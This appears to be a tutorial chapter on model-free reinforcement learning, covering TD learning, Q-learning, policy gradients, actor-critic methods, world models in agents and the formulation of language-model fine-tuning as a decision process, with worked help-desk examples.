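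The other obstacle, which can arise in a problem of any size, is that all the methods above use the transition probabilities, and often nobody knows them. Suppose the designers of the help desk believe that a question clears up a vague request with probability 0.8, while the true probability is $p$. The policy they compute, asking until the request is clear, is worth $9 - 1/p$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 7, and the policy is still the best one. At $p = 0.1$ it is −1, and answering every request at once would be better because that policy is worth 4. Howard's team could estimate the probabilities from mailing records. Without such records, or with too many states to tabulate, an agent has to learn from samples of its own experience.

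## How can an agent learn without a model of its environment?

A model-free method keeps the Bellman equation but replaces its average over possible next states with outcomes the agent has observed. "Model" here means the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, not a language model, which is a policy. An assistant that has asked many questions about vague requests and recorded the results can estimate the value of asking without knowing that a question succeeds with probability 0.8.

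### Averaging complete returns

The simplest model-free method is Monte Carlo estimation. The agent follows its policy to the end of an episode, notes the return $G$ that followed each state, and averages these returns over many episodes. It can keep a running average without storing the old returns:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big(G - V(s)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ is $1/n$ for the $n$-th return from state $s$, which makes $V(s)$ the ordinary average of those returns. A constant step size would instead give more weight to recent returns.

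The help-desk policy that asks until the request is clear and then answers has a return of 9 minus the number of questions. The return is 8 in 80 per cent of episodes, 7 in 16 per cent, and lower in the rest, with an average of 7.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.56. An agent can estimate the average from sampled episodes, but it needs about 3,100 of them for a typical error of 0.01, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The Bellman equation gave 7.75 exactly in one line, but that calculation required knowing the 0.8 probability that a question makes the request clear.

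Monte Carlo estimation doesn't use the Markov property, so the average return it computes for a state is still correct for the policy being evaluated even if the state's description omits something important. However, the agent learns nothing until the episode ends, and each return is affected by chance at every later step.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a state's value after a single step:

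$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big).$$

The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ is one random sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the current values. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro published in 1951 for solving an equation $x = F(x)$ when only noisy measurements of $F$ are available. The method moves $x$ a small distance towards each measurement, and the noise averages out over many steps. TD learning does this with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as $F$. The difference in brackets is the TD error.

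The target contains $V(s')$, which is itself an estimate. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. Suppose $V(\text{vague}) = 4$ and the assistant asks a question that fails, so it receives a reward of $-1$ and stays in the vague state. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no discount, the target is $-1 + 4 = 3$. The value of the vague state falls to 3.5 immediately, whereas a Monte Carlo learner would update it only after the episode ended.

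A TD target varies less than a full return because it includes the randomness of only one step, but it is biased as long as the next state's estimated value is wrong. If $V(\text{clear})$ were 5 instead of 9, every successful question would give a target of 4 instead of 8, and asking more questions would not help until the assistant had corrected $V(\text{clear})$. The values of early states are therefore slow to reflect a late reward. In a process with ten successive states, a single reward at the end and all values starting at zero, a learner that updates after each step needs ten episodes to change the first state's value, while Monte Carlo estimation needs one.

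### Q-learning

TD learning evaluates a given policy. Q-learning applies the same idea to the Bellman optimality equation and so estimates the values of the best policy:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

Suppose the help-desk assistant starts with the correct values for answering, $Q(\text{vague}, \text{answer}) = 4$ and $Q(\text{clear}, \text{answer}) = 9$, but with $Q(\text{vague}, \text{ask}) = 0$. It asks three questions, the second of which fails, and updates its estimate with a step size of 0.5.

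| Next state | Target | Old $Q(\text{vague}, \text{ask})$ | New $Q(\text{vague}, \text{ask})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | $-1 + 9 = 8$ | 0 | 4 |
| vague | $-1 + \max(4, 4) = 3$ | 4 | 3.5 |
| clear | $-1 + 9 = 8$ | 3.5 | 5.75 |

The true value is 7.75. When the estimate equals 7.75, the target is 8 with probability 0.8 and 6.75 with probability 0.2, so the updates balance on average because $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 6.75 = 7.75$. But with a constant step size of 0.5, the estimate never settles there. A failed question lowers it from 7.75 to 7.25, and a successful one raises it to 7.875. In the long run, it varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.32.

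Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-learning* (1992) that the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under the following conditions. The agent keeps a separate entry for each state and action, rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1. It updates every entry infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ satisfy

$$\sum_n \eta_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \eta_n^2 < \infty.$$

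The first condition lets the estimate move any distance from a bad starting guess, and the second makes the noise die out. The choice $\eta_n = 1/n$ meets both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second. Tsitsiklis (1994) extended the result to undiscounted problems such as the help desk, under conditions similar to those for stochastic shortest paths.

The theorem does not require the agent to follow the policy it is learning about. The target uses the value of the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one, so Q-learning can use data from an old policy or from another agent. Such data are called off-policy, whereas on-policy data come from the policy being evaluated or improved.

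The requirement to keep updating every entry is harder to meet than it looks. An assistant that started with the values above and always took the action with the highest Q-value would answer every vague request, because 4 is more than 0. It would never ask a question and never find out that asking is worth 7.75. The usual remedy is to take a random action now and then. Vernade and colleagues point out that this secures convergence in the long run but may use a great many samples, because random actions don't look for information where it is most lacking. (A language model that starts from pretraining faces a different version of this problem.)

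### What the missing model costs

An agent could also use its samples to estimate the transition probabilities and then run dynamic programming on the estimates, which is called model-based reinforcement learning. This requires storing up to $S^2A$ numbers for the transitions, while Q-learning stores only $SA$ numbers. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is a billion numbers compared with 100,000.

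Q-learning pays for the saving in data. Chen and colleagues compare the methods in a setting where the learner can draw a next state from any state-action pair it likes. To get every Q-value within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, Q-learning needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms. The best model-based methods replace the fourth power by a third. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that difference amounts to a factor of about 100. It isn't an artefact of a loose proof, because they also give a process with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning, with the usual step sizes, cannot do better. TD learning for a fixed policy has no such handicap and matches the best possible rate.

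The likely cause is the maximum that Q-learning takes over its value estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the estimate of each is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is $+1$ three times out of four, so the average of the maximum is 0.5. Q-learning carries this overestimate into the values of earlier states. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any model-free method can reach the optimal rate in all regimes without giving up its advantage in memory.

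### Policy gradients

Q-learning finds a policy indirectly, by learning values and choosing the action with the highest one. When there are many actions, finding that maximum can take a lot of computation. The alternative is to give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. Computing that direction, the gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$, seems to require knowing how the environment responds to a change in behaviour.

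It doesn't, as Williams showed in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). The probability of an episode $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$. The return $G(\tau)$ of a given episode doesn't depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the gradient is

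$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is the step at which the transition probabilities drop out. The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, and

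$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The transition probabilities still determine which episodes occur, but the agent doesn't need to know them because it samples episodes by acting in the environment. Williams's algorithm, REINFORCE, runs some episodes, computes the expression in brackets for each, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average.

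The formula credits every action with the whole return, including rewards that came before it. Those earlier rewards only add noise. Given the history up to $s_t$, they are fixed numbers, and they multiply a term whose average is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Dropping them leaves the rewards from step $t$ onwards, whose average is $\gamma^t Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$. Collecting terms by state and action with the occupancy measure gives the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999):

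$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

A change in $\theta$ also changes how often the policy visits each state, but no derivative of $\mu^\pi$ appears.

The help desk allows a check. Let the assistant ask about a vague request with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and always answer a clear one. Its value is $J = (4 + 2.2p)/(1 - 0.2p)$, and direct differentiation at $\theta = 0$, where $p = 0.5$, gives a gradient of about 0.926. For the theorem one needs the values of this coin-tossing policy: $Q(\text{vague}, \text{ask}) \approx 7.33$, $Q(\text{vague}, \text{answer}) = 4$, and $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ expected visits to the vague state. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $0.5$ for asking and $-0.5$ for answering, so the theorem gives

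$$1.11 \times \big(0.5 \times 7.33 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5\big) \approx 0.926.$$

### Baselines

In this example, a sampled question contributes $7.33 \times 0.5 \approx 3.67$ to the gradient and a sampled answer contributes $4 \times (-0.5) = -2$. The answer's contribution pushes the policy towards answering, the worse action, only because its return of 4 is positive. A sampled action with a positive return always becomes more probable. The average over both actions correctly favours asking, but individual samples push the policy in opposite directions.

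A baseline $b(s)$ removes most of this noise. One subtracts it from the Q-value before multiplying, and the average doesn't change, because for every state

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The proof works for any $b(s)$, however poor, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled action, because the proof takes it outside the sum over actions. In the extreme case $b(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)$, every update would be zero.

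The usual baseline is $b(s) = V^\pi(s)$, which turns the Q-value into the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$. For the coin-tossing assistant, $V(\text{vague}) \approx 5.67$, so the advantages are $+1.67$ for asking and $-1.67$ for answering. Both samples now contribute $+0.83$, so the choice of action no longer adds noise, but only because the two actions are equally likely. An agent that uses sampled returns instead of exact Q-values still has the noise in those returns.

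### Actors and critics

An agent doesn't know $V^\pi$ or $Q^\pi$, so it has to estimate them. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the critic is a learned value function, here $q_w$ with parameters $w$. After observing a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the agent draws a next action $a'$ from its policy and makes two updates:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_w \big(r + \gamma\, q_w(s',a') - q_w(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_w q_w(s,a),$$

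$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \big(q_w(s,a) - v(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the critic's average over the policy's actions. The first line is TD learning and the second is a policy gradient step with a baseline.

Vernade and colleagues describe actor-critic learning as approximate policy iteration. The critic only approximates the values of the current policy, and the actor shifts slightly towards actions that the critic estimates are better than average instead of switching to the best one. Not every round is guaranteed to improve the policy, because that guarantee requires correct values. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor will learn to take that action.

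One demonstration uses the soft actor-critic algorithm to train Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent stores its latest 100,000 transitions in a replay buffer and updates its policy and critic networks on random batches, typically of 256 transitions. It learned to run after about 200,000 samples. The algorithm trains two critics to counter overestimation of values, and it computes their training targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), common in the training of language models, also pairs a policy with a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

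### Why learning can diverge

Watkins and Dayan's theorem assumes that action values are stored in a table. A neural network shares its parameters among states, so an update for one state changes the values of others. With bootstrapping, those changes can feed back into the targets of later updates.

Two states are enough to show it. The process goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then ends, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has one parameter $w$ and estimates $V(s_1) = w$ and $V(s_2) = 2w$, which is exactly right at $w = 0$. The TD update at $s_1$ is

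$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big(1 + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\big)\, w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. Raising the estimate for $s_1$ raises the target 1.8 times as much, so each update widens the gap between them. If the data contain only transitions from $s_1$, $w$ grows more than two-thousandfold in 100 updates.

This divergence requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together. On-policy data would include the step from $s_2$ to the end in every episode, and the update for that step multiplies $w$ by 0.6. A whole episode would then multiply $w$ by about 0.65, so $w$ would shrink to zero. Using complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets would also prevent divergence, because the return from $s_1$ is 0 and each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9. With a separate table entry for each state, $V(s_1)$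 would settle at 0.9 times $V(s_2)$, which may be wrong but is finite.

Baird published a well-known example of divergence in *Residual Algorithms* (1995), with zero rewards and an approximator that could represent the true values exactly. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning converges for a fixed policy if the estimate is linear in its parameters and the data come from that policy. They also constructed a nonlinear approximator for which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data, so training a neural network on-policy does not guarantee convergence.

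Researchers have designed gradient TD methods that avoid the problem. Vernade and colleagues report that these haven't been widely adopted, and that standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic have no convergence guarantee. Such algorithms also draw states from the replay buffer instead of weighting them as the policy gradient theorem requires. Some evidence suggests that this mismatch does little harm when the networks are large enough. Experiments show that these algorithms often work, which one can't infer from the theory of tabular methods.

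### What "model-free" does not mean

The term "model-free" describes an algorithm. Chen and colleagues call a method model-free if it needs much less memory than a full model would. A replay buffer is a borderline case under this definition. It stores real transitions, and Vernade and colleagues note that replaying them resembles planning with a model made of raw data.

An algorithm can be model-free even when the transitions are known. Most experiments run in a simulator whose code determines every next state, but the algorithm treats the simulator as a black box. Developers also train language models this way, even though the transition, which appends a token to the text, is very well understood.

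A policy trained without a model still depends on its environment. When Vernade and colleagues halved the friction in the joints of their trained runner, its performance dropped sharply, because training had fitted the policy to the original joints. Does the policy then contain information about those joints, and if so, could someone extract it?

### World models inside model-free agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to test a version of this claim mathematically. Their agent receives a goal along with the history and chooses actions deterministically. It counts as competent if, for every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals, its probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the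 best possible. The environment must be finite and fully observed, with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and every state reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate every transition probability $p = P(s' \mid s,a)$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose new requests keep arriving at a help desk, and the agent can meet its goal in two ways. It can start with one action and then ask about 50 vague requests, of which at most $k$ become clear, or start with a different action and then ask about 50, of which more than $k$ become clear. The agent can't influence how many questions succeed, so its first action shows only which outcome it treats as more likely. As $k$ rises, its choice flips near $k = 40$, which gives the hidden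 probability of $40/50 = 0.8$. For $p = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error bound is about 0.06, and it shrinks as the goals get longer.

Richens and colleagues prove that when an optimal agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy implies no non-trivial bound on the transition probabilities. The policy shows which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how much better it is than the others.

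*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta < 1/2$, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The error bound for randomising agents is weaker, but it still falls to zero as $n$ grows. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at, but this number is still very large and grows exponentially with the length of the goals. Competence at such an odd collection of goals is a strong assumption about any real agent. The theorems show that the policy determines the transition probabilities, but not whether the agent represents them anywhere or plans with them.

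Q-values reveal more than choices do, because they are numbers. With $\gamma = 0$ and a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state, the Q-value of an action is simply the probability of reaching that state. For the help desk, suppose an observer knows the rewards and the optimal values, but not how often questions succeed. If a question can only leave a request vague or make it clear, the Bellman equation

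$$7.75 = -1 + 9p + 7.75\,(1 - p)$$

has the single solution $p = 0.8$. Now suppose the user may also give up, which ends the episode with nothing. Then the same Q-values fit a second help desk, in which a question succeeds with probability 0.972 and drives the user away otherwise. The two desks differ for an agent that earns a point only when a request becomes clear. Asking repeatedly is worth 1 at the first desk and 0.972 at the second, so a second reward function tells them apart.

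Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turn this into a general method. For a given state and action, let $P$ be the list of next-state probabilities and let $Q$ be the list of Q-values, one for each goal the agent has trained on. The Bellman equation becomes the linear system $MP = Q$, where $M$ has a row for each goal and a column for each next state, with entries equal to the reward plus the discounted value. Their algorithm, P-learning, holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts $P$ until the equation holds:

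$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, M^{\top}(MP - Q).$$

It converges to the true probabilities if the Q-values are exact and the columns of $M$ are linearly independent. If the columns are linearly dependent, the result depends partly on the starting guess.

How many goals are enough depends on the environment. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because each possible next state then has a distinct value that identifies it. A maze with one rewarded exit is an exception, because squares equally far from the exit have the same value. In a finite stochastic environment, having as many goals as states is enough, again for almost every choice of rewards. If each action can lead to at most $N$ known states, $N - 1$ goals are enough, as in the help desk example. Varying the discount factor or the policy cannot always replace varying the reward. With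 four or more states, some environments cannot be identified using a single reward function, whatever the discount factors and policies.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on agents trained with a neural-network version of Q-learning. In FourRooms, a small grid world, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly with one goal when moves were deterministic, four goals when wind sometimes displaced the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. The experiments don't establish that fewer goals would have failed.

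In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent was trained on four goals, all fingertip positions. Its Q-values were rather poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. P-learning compares the Q-values only with one another, so errors that neighbouring states share may largely cancel. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal for goals the agent had never seen, including reaching a given joint velocity.

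Across networks of different depths and widths, agents with higher returns in Reacher had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of $-0.98$ between return and model error. This doesn't show that the accurate model caused the performance, because a larger network could improve both. A result from MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, is another reason for caution. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The models therefore had nearly the same errors, which could come from the agents' shared training set-up or from the extraction.

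The method needs the agent's reward functions as well as its Q-values. Letcher and colleagues haven't extended it to partially observed environments, to agents that learn no Q-values, or to very large finite state spaces. These limits exclude most language models as developers train them today. Letcher and colleagues suggest the method as a starting point for auditing, since an agent trained on one set of goals may contain enough information to pursue other goals.

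Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, started from a known model instead. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and had it write a program as the policy. Codex could test and revise the program but did no reinforcement learning on the task. The programs beat the model-free baselines on 15 of 16 tasks with online feedback, often with far less experience. In a grid world where the agent has to unlock a door, they reached 80 per cent success after about 1,800 steps. DreamerV3, which learns a model from experience and trains inside it, took 400,000 steps, and a neural-network version of Q-learning never reached 80 per cent.

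Part of that advantage presumably comes from the coding agent's pretraining, though Zhang and colleagues report that policies written with access to the source code did better than those written without it. The saving was small for a simulated two-legged walker, at about 530,000 steps against 633,000 for PPO. In tests on recorded locomotion data, the written policies scored 59.9 on average, compared with 80.6 for the best reinforcement learning baseline. Even an agent that knows a walking robot's transition rules exactly still has to find a good policy.

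## What is the decision process when a language model is fine-tuned?

Developers fine-tune language models with model-free methods even though they know the transition rule, because the process has too many states to work through and every score takes effort to obtain. In the basic form of this training, the model gets one prompt, writes one response and receives one score. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that dialogue is more complicated because the next state depends on the human's reply.

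### Two views of one response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$ the response, whose last token is normally a special end token.

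In the token-level view, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the transition appends the chosen token. Suppose the help-desk assistant is a language model and the prompt is "My screen is black." If the first action is "Is", the next state is "My screen is black. Is". Five more actions ("it", "plugged", "in", "?" and the end token) complete the response, which gets a score. In the earlier help-desk process, asking was a single action and the user's answer led to a new state. Here asking takes six actions and the user never replies, so the score has to reflect how useful the question would have been.

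In the sequence-level view, the whole response is one action, and the process is a contextual bandit.

| Part of the process | Token-level view | Sequence-level view |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt plus the tokens so far | the prompt |
| Action | the next token | the whole response |
| Transition | appends the token | none |
| End of the episode | at an end token or a length limit | after the one action |
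| Reward | usually 0 until the last token, then the score | the score |
| Discount factor | usually 1 | not needed |

The same network is the policy in both views. It gives a probability for each next token, and the probability of a whole response is their product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

### Where the reward comes from

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward function. Appending tokens doesn't produce a score, so developers have to build a reward function.

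One way is to learn it from human comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

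Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the collected comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, so comparisons the network already predicts well barely change the network. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design as a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number.

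Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predictions, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ doesn't change them. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The model also multiplies odds, so if people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, it predicts that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1. It can't represent a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It represents disagreement between annotators as a small difference in quality, even if they disagree because they want different things. Such disagreement is common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

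The other main source of reward is a program that checks the response. Developers call this a verifiable reward. The program may compare a final answer with the known solution, run unit tests on code, or check that the text follows a required format. In one task that Clay and colleagues use, the model must count the integer solutions of an equation and receives 1 if its final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value function is the probability of ending with a correct answer. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this reward also depends on data, since no oracle can judge every mathematical answer.

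Yang and colleagues describe a further option, in which another language model acts as the judge and gives the score directly.

### Why both views have the same best policies

Suppose that the only reward is a score $R(x,y)$ on the finished response, that there is no discount, and that every episode ends. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, make the same assumptions and note that in practice a maximum length ensures that episodes end. The return in the token-level view is then $0 + \dots + 0 + R(x,y) = R(x,y)$. Because every transition has probability 1, an episode's probability is the prompt's probability $\rho(x)$ times the product of the token probabilities, which is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. The expected return is therefore

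$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

This is also the expected reward of the contextual bandit, so a given policy has the same value in both views.

The two views have the same best policies if they also allow the same policies. Every token-level policy defines a distribution over responses through the product above. Conversely, a token-level policy can produce any distribution $q$ over finished responses to $x$. Let $q(z)$ be the total probability of the responses that begin with the partial text $z$. After $z$, the policy chooses the next token $v$ with probability $q(zv)/q(z)$. When these fractions are multiplied along a response, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the response's probability under $q$. (Partial texts with probability zero never arise, so any choice works there.) Both views therefore contain the same policies with the same values,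 and the best policies put all their probability for each prompt on the highest-scoring responses.

The first update is also the same. REINFORCE computes the same gradient whether it treats the whole response as one action or each token as a separate action, because $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

A discount breaks the equivalence, because the token-level return becomes $\gamma^{n-1} R(x,y)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a score of 1 shrinks to 0.38 for a response of 20 tokens and to 0.006 for one of 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that a discount could be a simple way to keep responses short. This works for positive scores, but delay moves a negative score towards zero, so a discount would reward padding out a bad response. With a Bradley-Terry reward the position of zero is arbitrary, so the choice of $c(x)$ would determine which responses should be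 short and which long. This problem doesn't arise without a discount, and Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks use $\gamma = 1$.

### What the token-level view adds

The token-level view also gives a value to every unfinished response, namely the expected final score given the text so far. Because transitions are deterministic and no reward arrives before the end, the Q-value of a token is the value of the text that includes it. The advantage of a token is therefore the change in value that it causes:

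$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $R(x,y)$ in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ for the last token. Over the whole response the intermediate values cancel, and the advantages add up to $R(x,y) - V(x)$.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem 40 per cent of the time. In one response it picks a suitable approach, which raises its chance to 70 per cent, then makes an arithmetic slip that lowers it to 10 per cent, and finally gives a wrong answer. The advantages of these three steps are $+0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.1$, which add up to $-0.4$. A sequence-level method has only the total and applies it to every token, so training on this response would make the good choice of approach less likely along with the slip.

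*SPPO* (2026) adopts the sequence-level view for reasoning tasks, so it only has to estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem in the prompt. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies when a model should abandon its reasoning and abstain, which requires the values of unfinished responses. Whether these values also improve training depends on how accurately a critic can estimate them.

The two views can also lead to different updates when the data come from a slightly different policy. Developers often generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and Han and Hu note that the two can give the same tokens different probabilities even with identical parameters. The usual correction weights the data by the ratio of the two probabilities. At the sequence level, the token ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens produces a weight of about 21,000.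 A token-level correction avoids such extremes by using each ratio separately, but it follows the gradient of a substitute objective because it doesn't correct for how often the other policy reaches each partial text.

Finally, the token-level view can use more detailed feedback than comparisons of whole responses, such as a separate score for each step of a proof. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley-Terry model at the token level by replacing $r(x,y)$ with the sum of the token rewards. Any two ways of dividing the same total among the tokens predict the same comparisons, so the comparisons can't show which tokens produced it. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in standard practice, where developers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then train the policy token by token. The proof above shows that the combination is consistent when the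 reward comes at the end of the response.

### A tree too large for dynamic programming

Every unfinished response has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The states that follow a prompt therefore form a tree, and once two responses differ at some token, they can never reach the same state.

In principle, backward induction could solve this tree by scoring every finished response and then giving each unfinished one the highest value among its continuations. It was fast in the help desk example because many histories led to the same two states. In a tree no histories merge, so backward induction is no faster than scoring every response and picking the highest.

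With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of responses of exactly 1,000 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

All the shorter responses together add only about 0.001%. Even with two tokens there are ten billion possible responses, and a reward model that scored 1,000 a second would take 116 days to score them all for a single prompt.

Sun and van der Schaar class the transitions as unknown in robotics and most video games, and as known in board games and language models. Go programs use the known rules to search the tree of possible moves. But the rules of Go also determine who has won, whereas the score of a response has to come from a reward model, a test run or a person. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) formalizes this difficulty. Its decision-maker can't change a token once it is chosen, doesn't know the scoring function in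 advance, and sees only a noisy score of the finished sequence.

Because the transitions are known, developers can return to any unfinished response and estimate its value by having the model complete it many times. Someone training a physical robot can rarely restore an earlier state so exactly.

Learning from samples also requires that good responses turn up in the samples. Pretraining makes a tree of this size manageable because it concentrates the probability on a tiny part of it. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5 per cent, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. Model size could explain this difference, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probability directly.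 Models first fine-tuned on the quotation learned quickly, while models fine-tuned to avoid it failed completely. They also found that a reward for partial success can teach a model responses that it almost never produced before.

### How the formulation developed

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this formulation in *Sequence Tutor* to networks that composed melodies and designed molecules. For melodies, the state was the notes so far and the action was the next note. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised the network being trained for moving away from it, as developers now do with a KL penalty. They called the system non-Markovian because each note can depend on all the earlier ones, but the Markov property holds when the state is the whole sequence so far.

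Ziegler and colleagues used human preferences to fine-tune a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2. They asked people to choose among four texts because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. The reward applied to whole responses, and they trained the model using PPO with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). In one task the model continued a passage by 24 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After 2 million training episodes with a reward model based on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the new continuations to those of the original model 86 per cent of the time.

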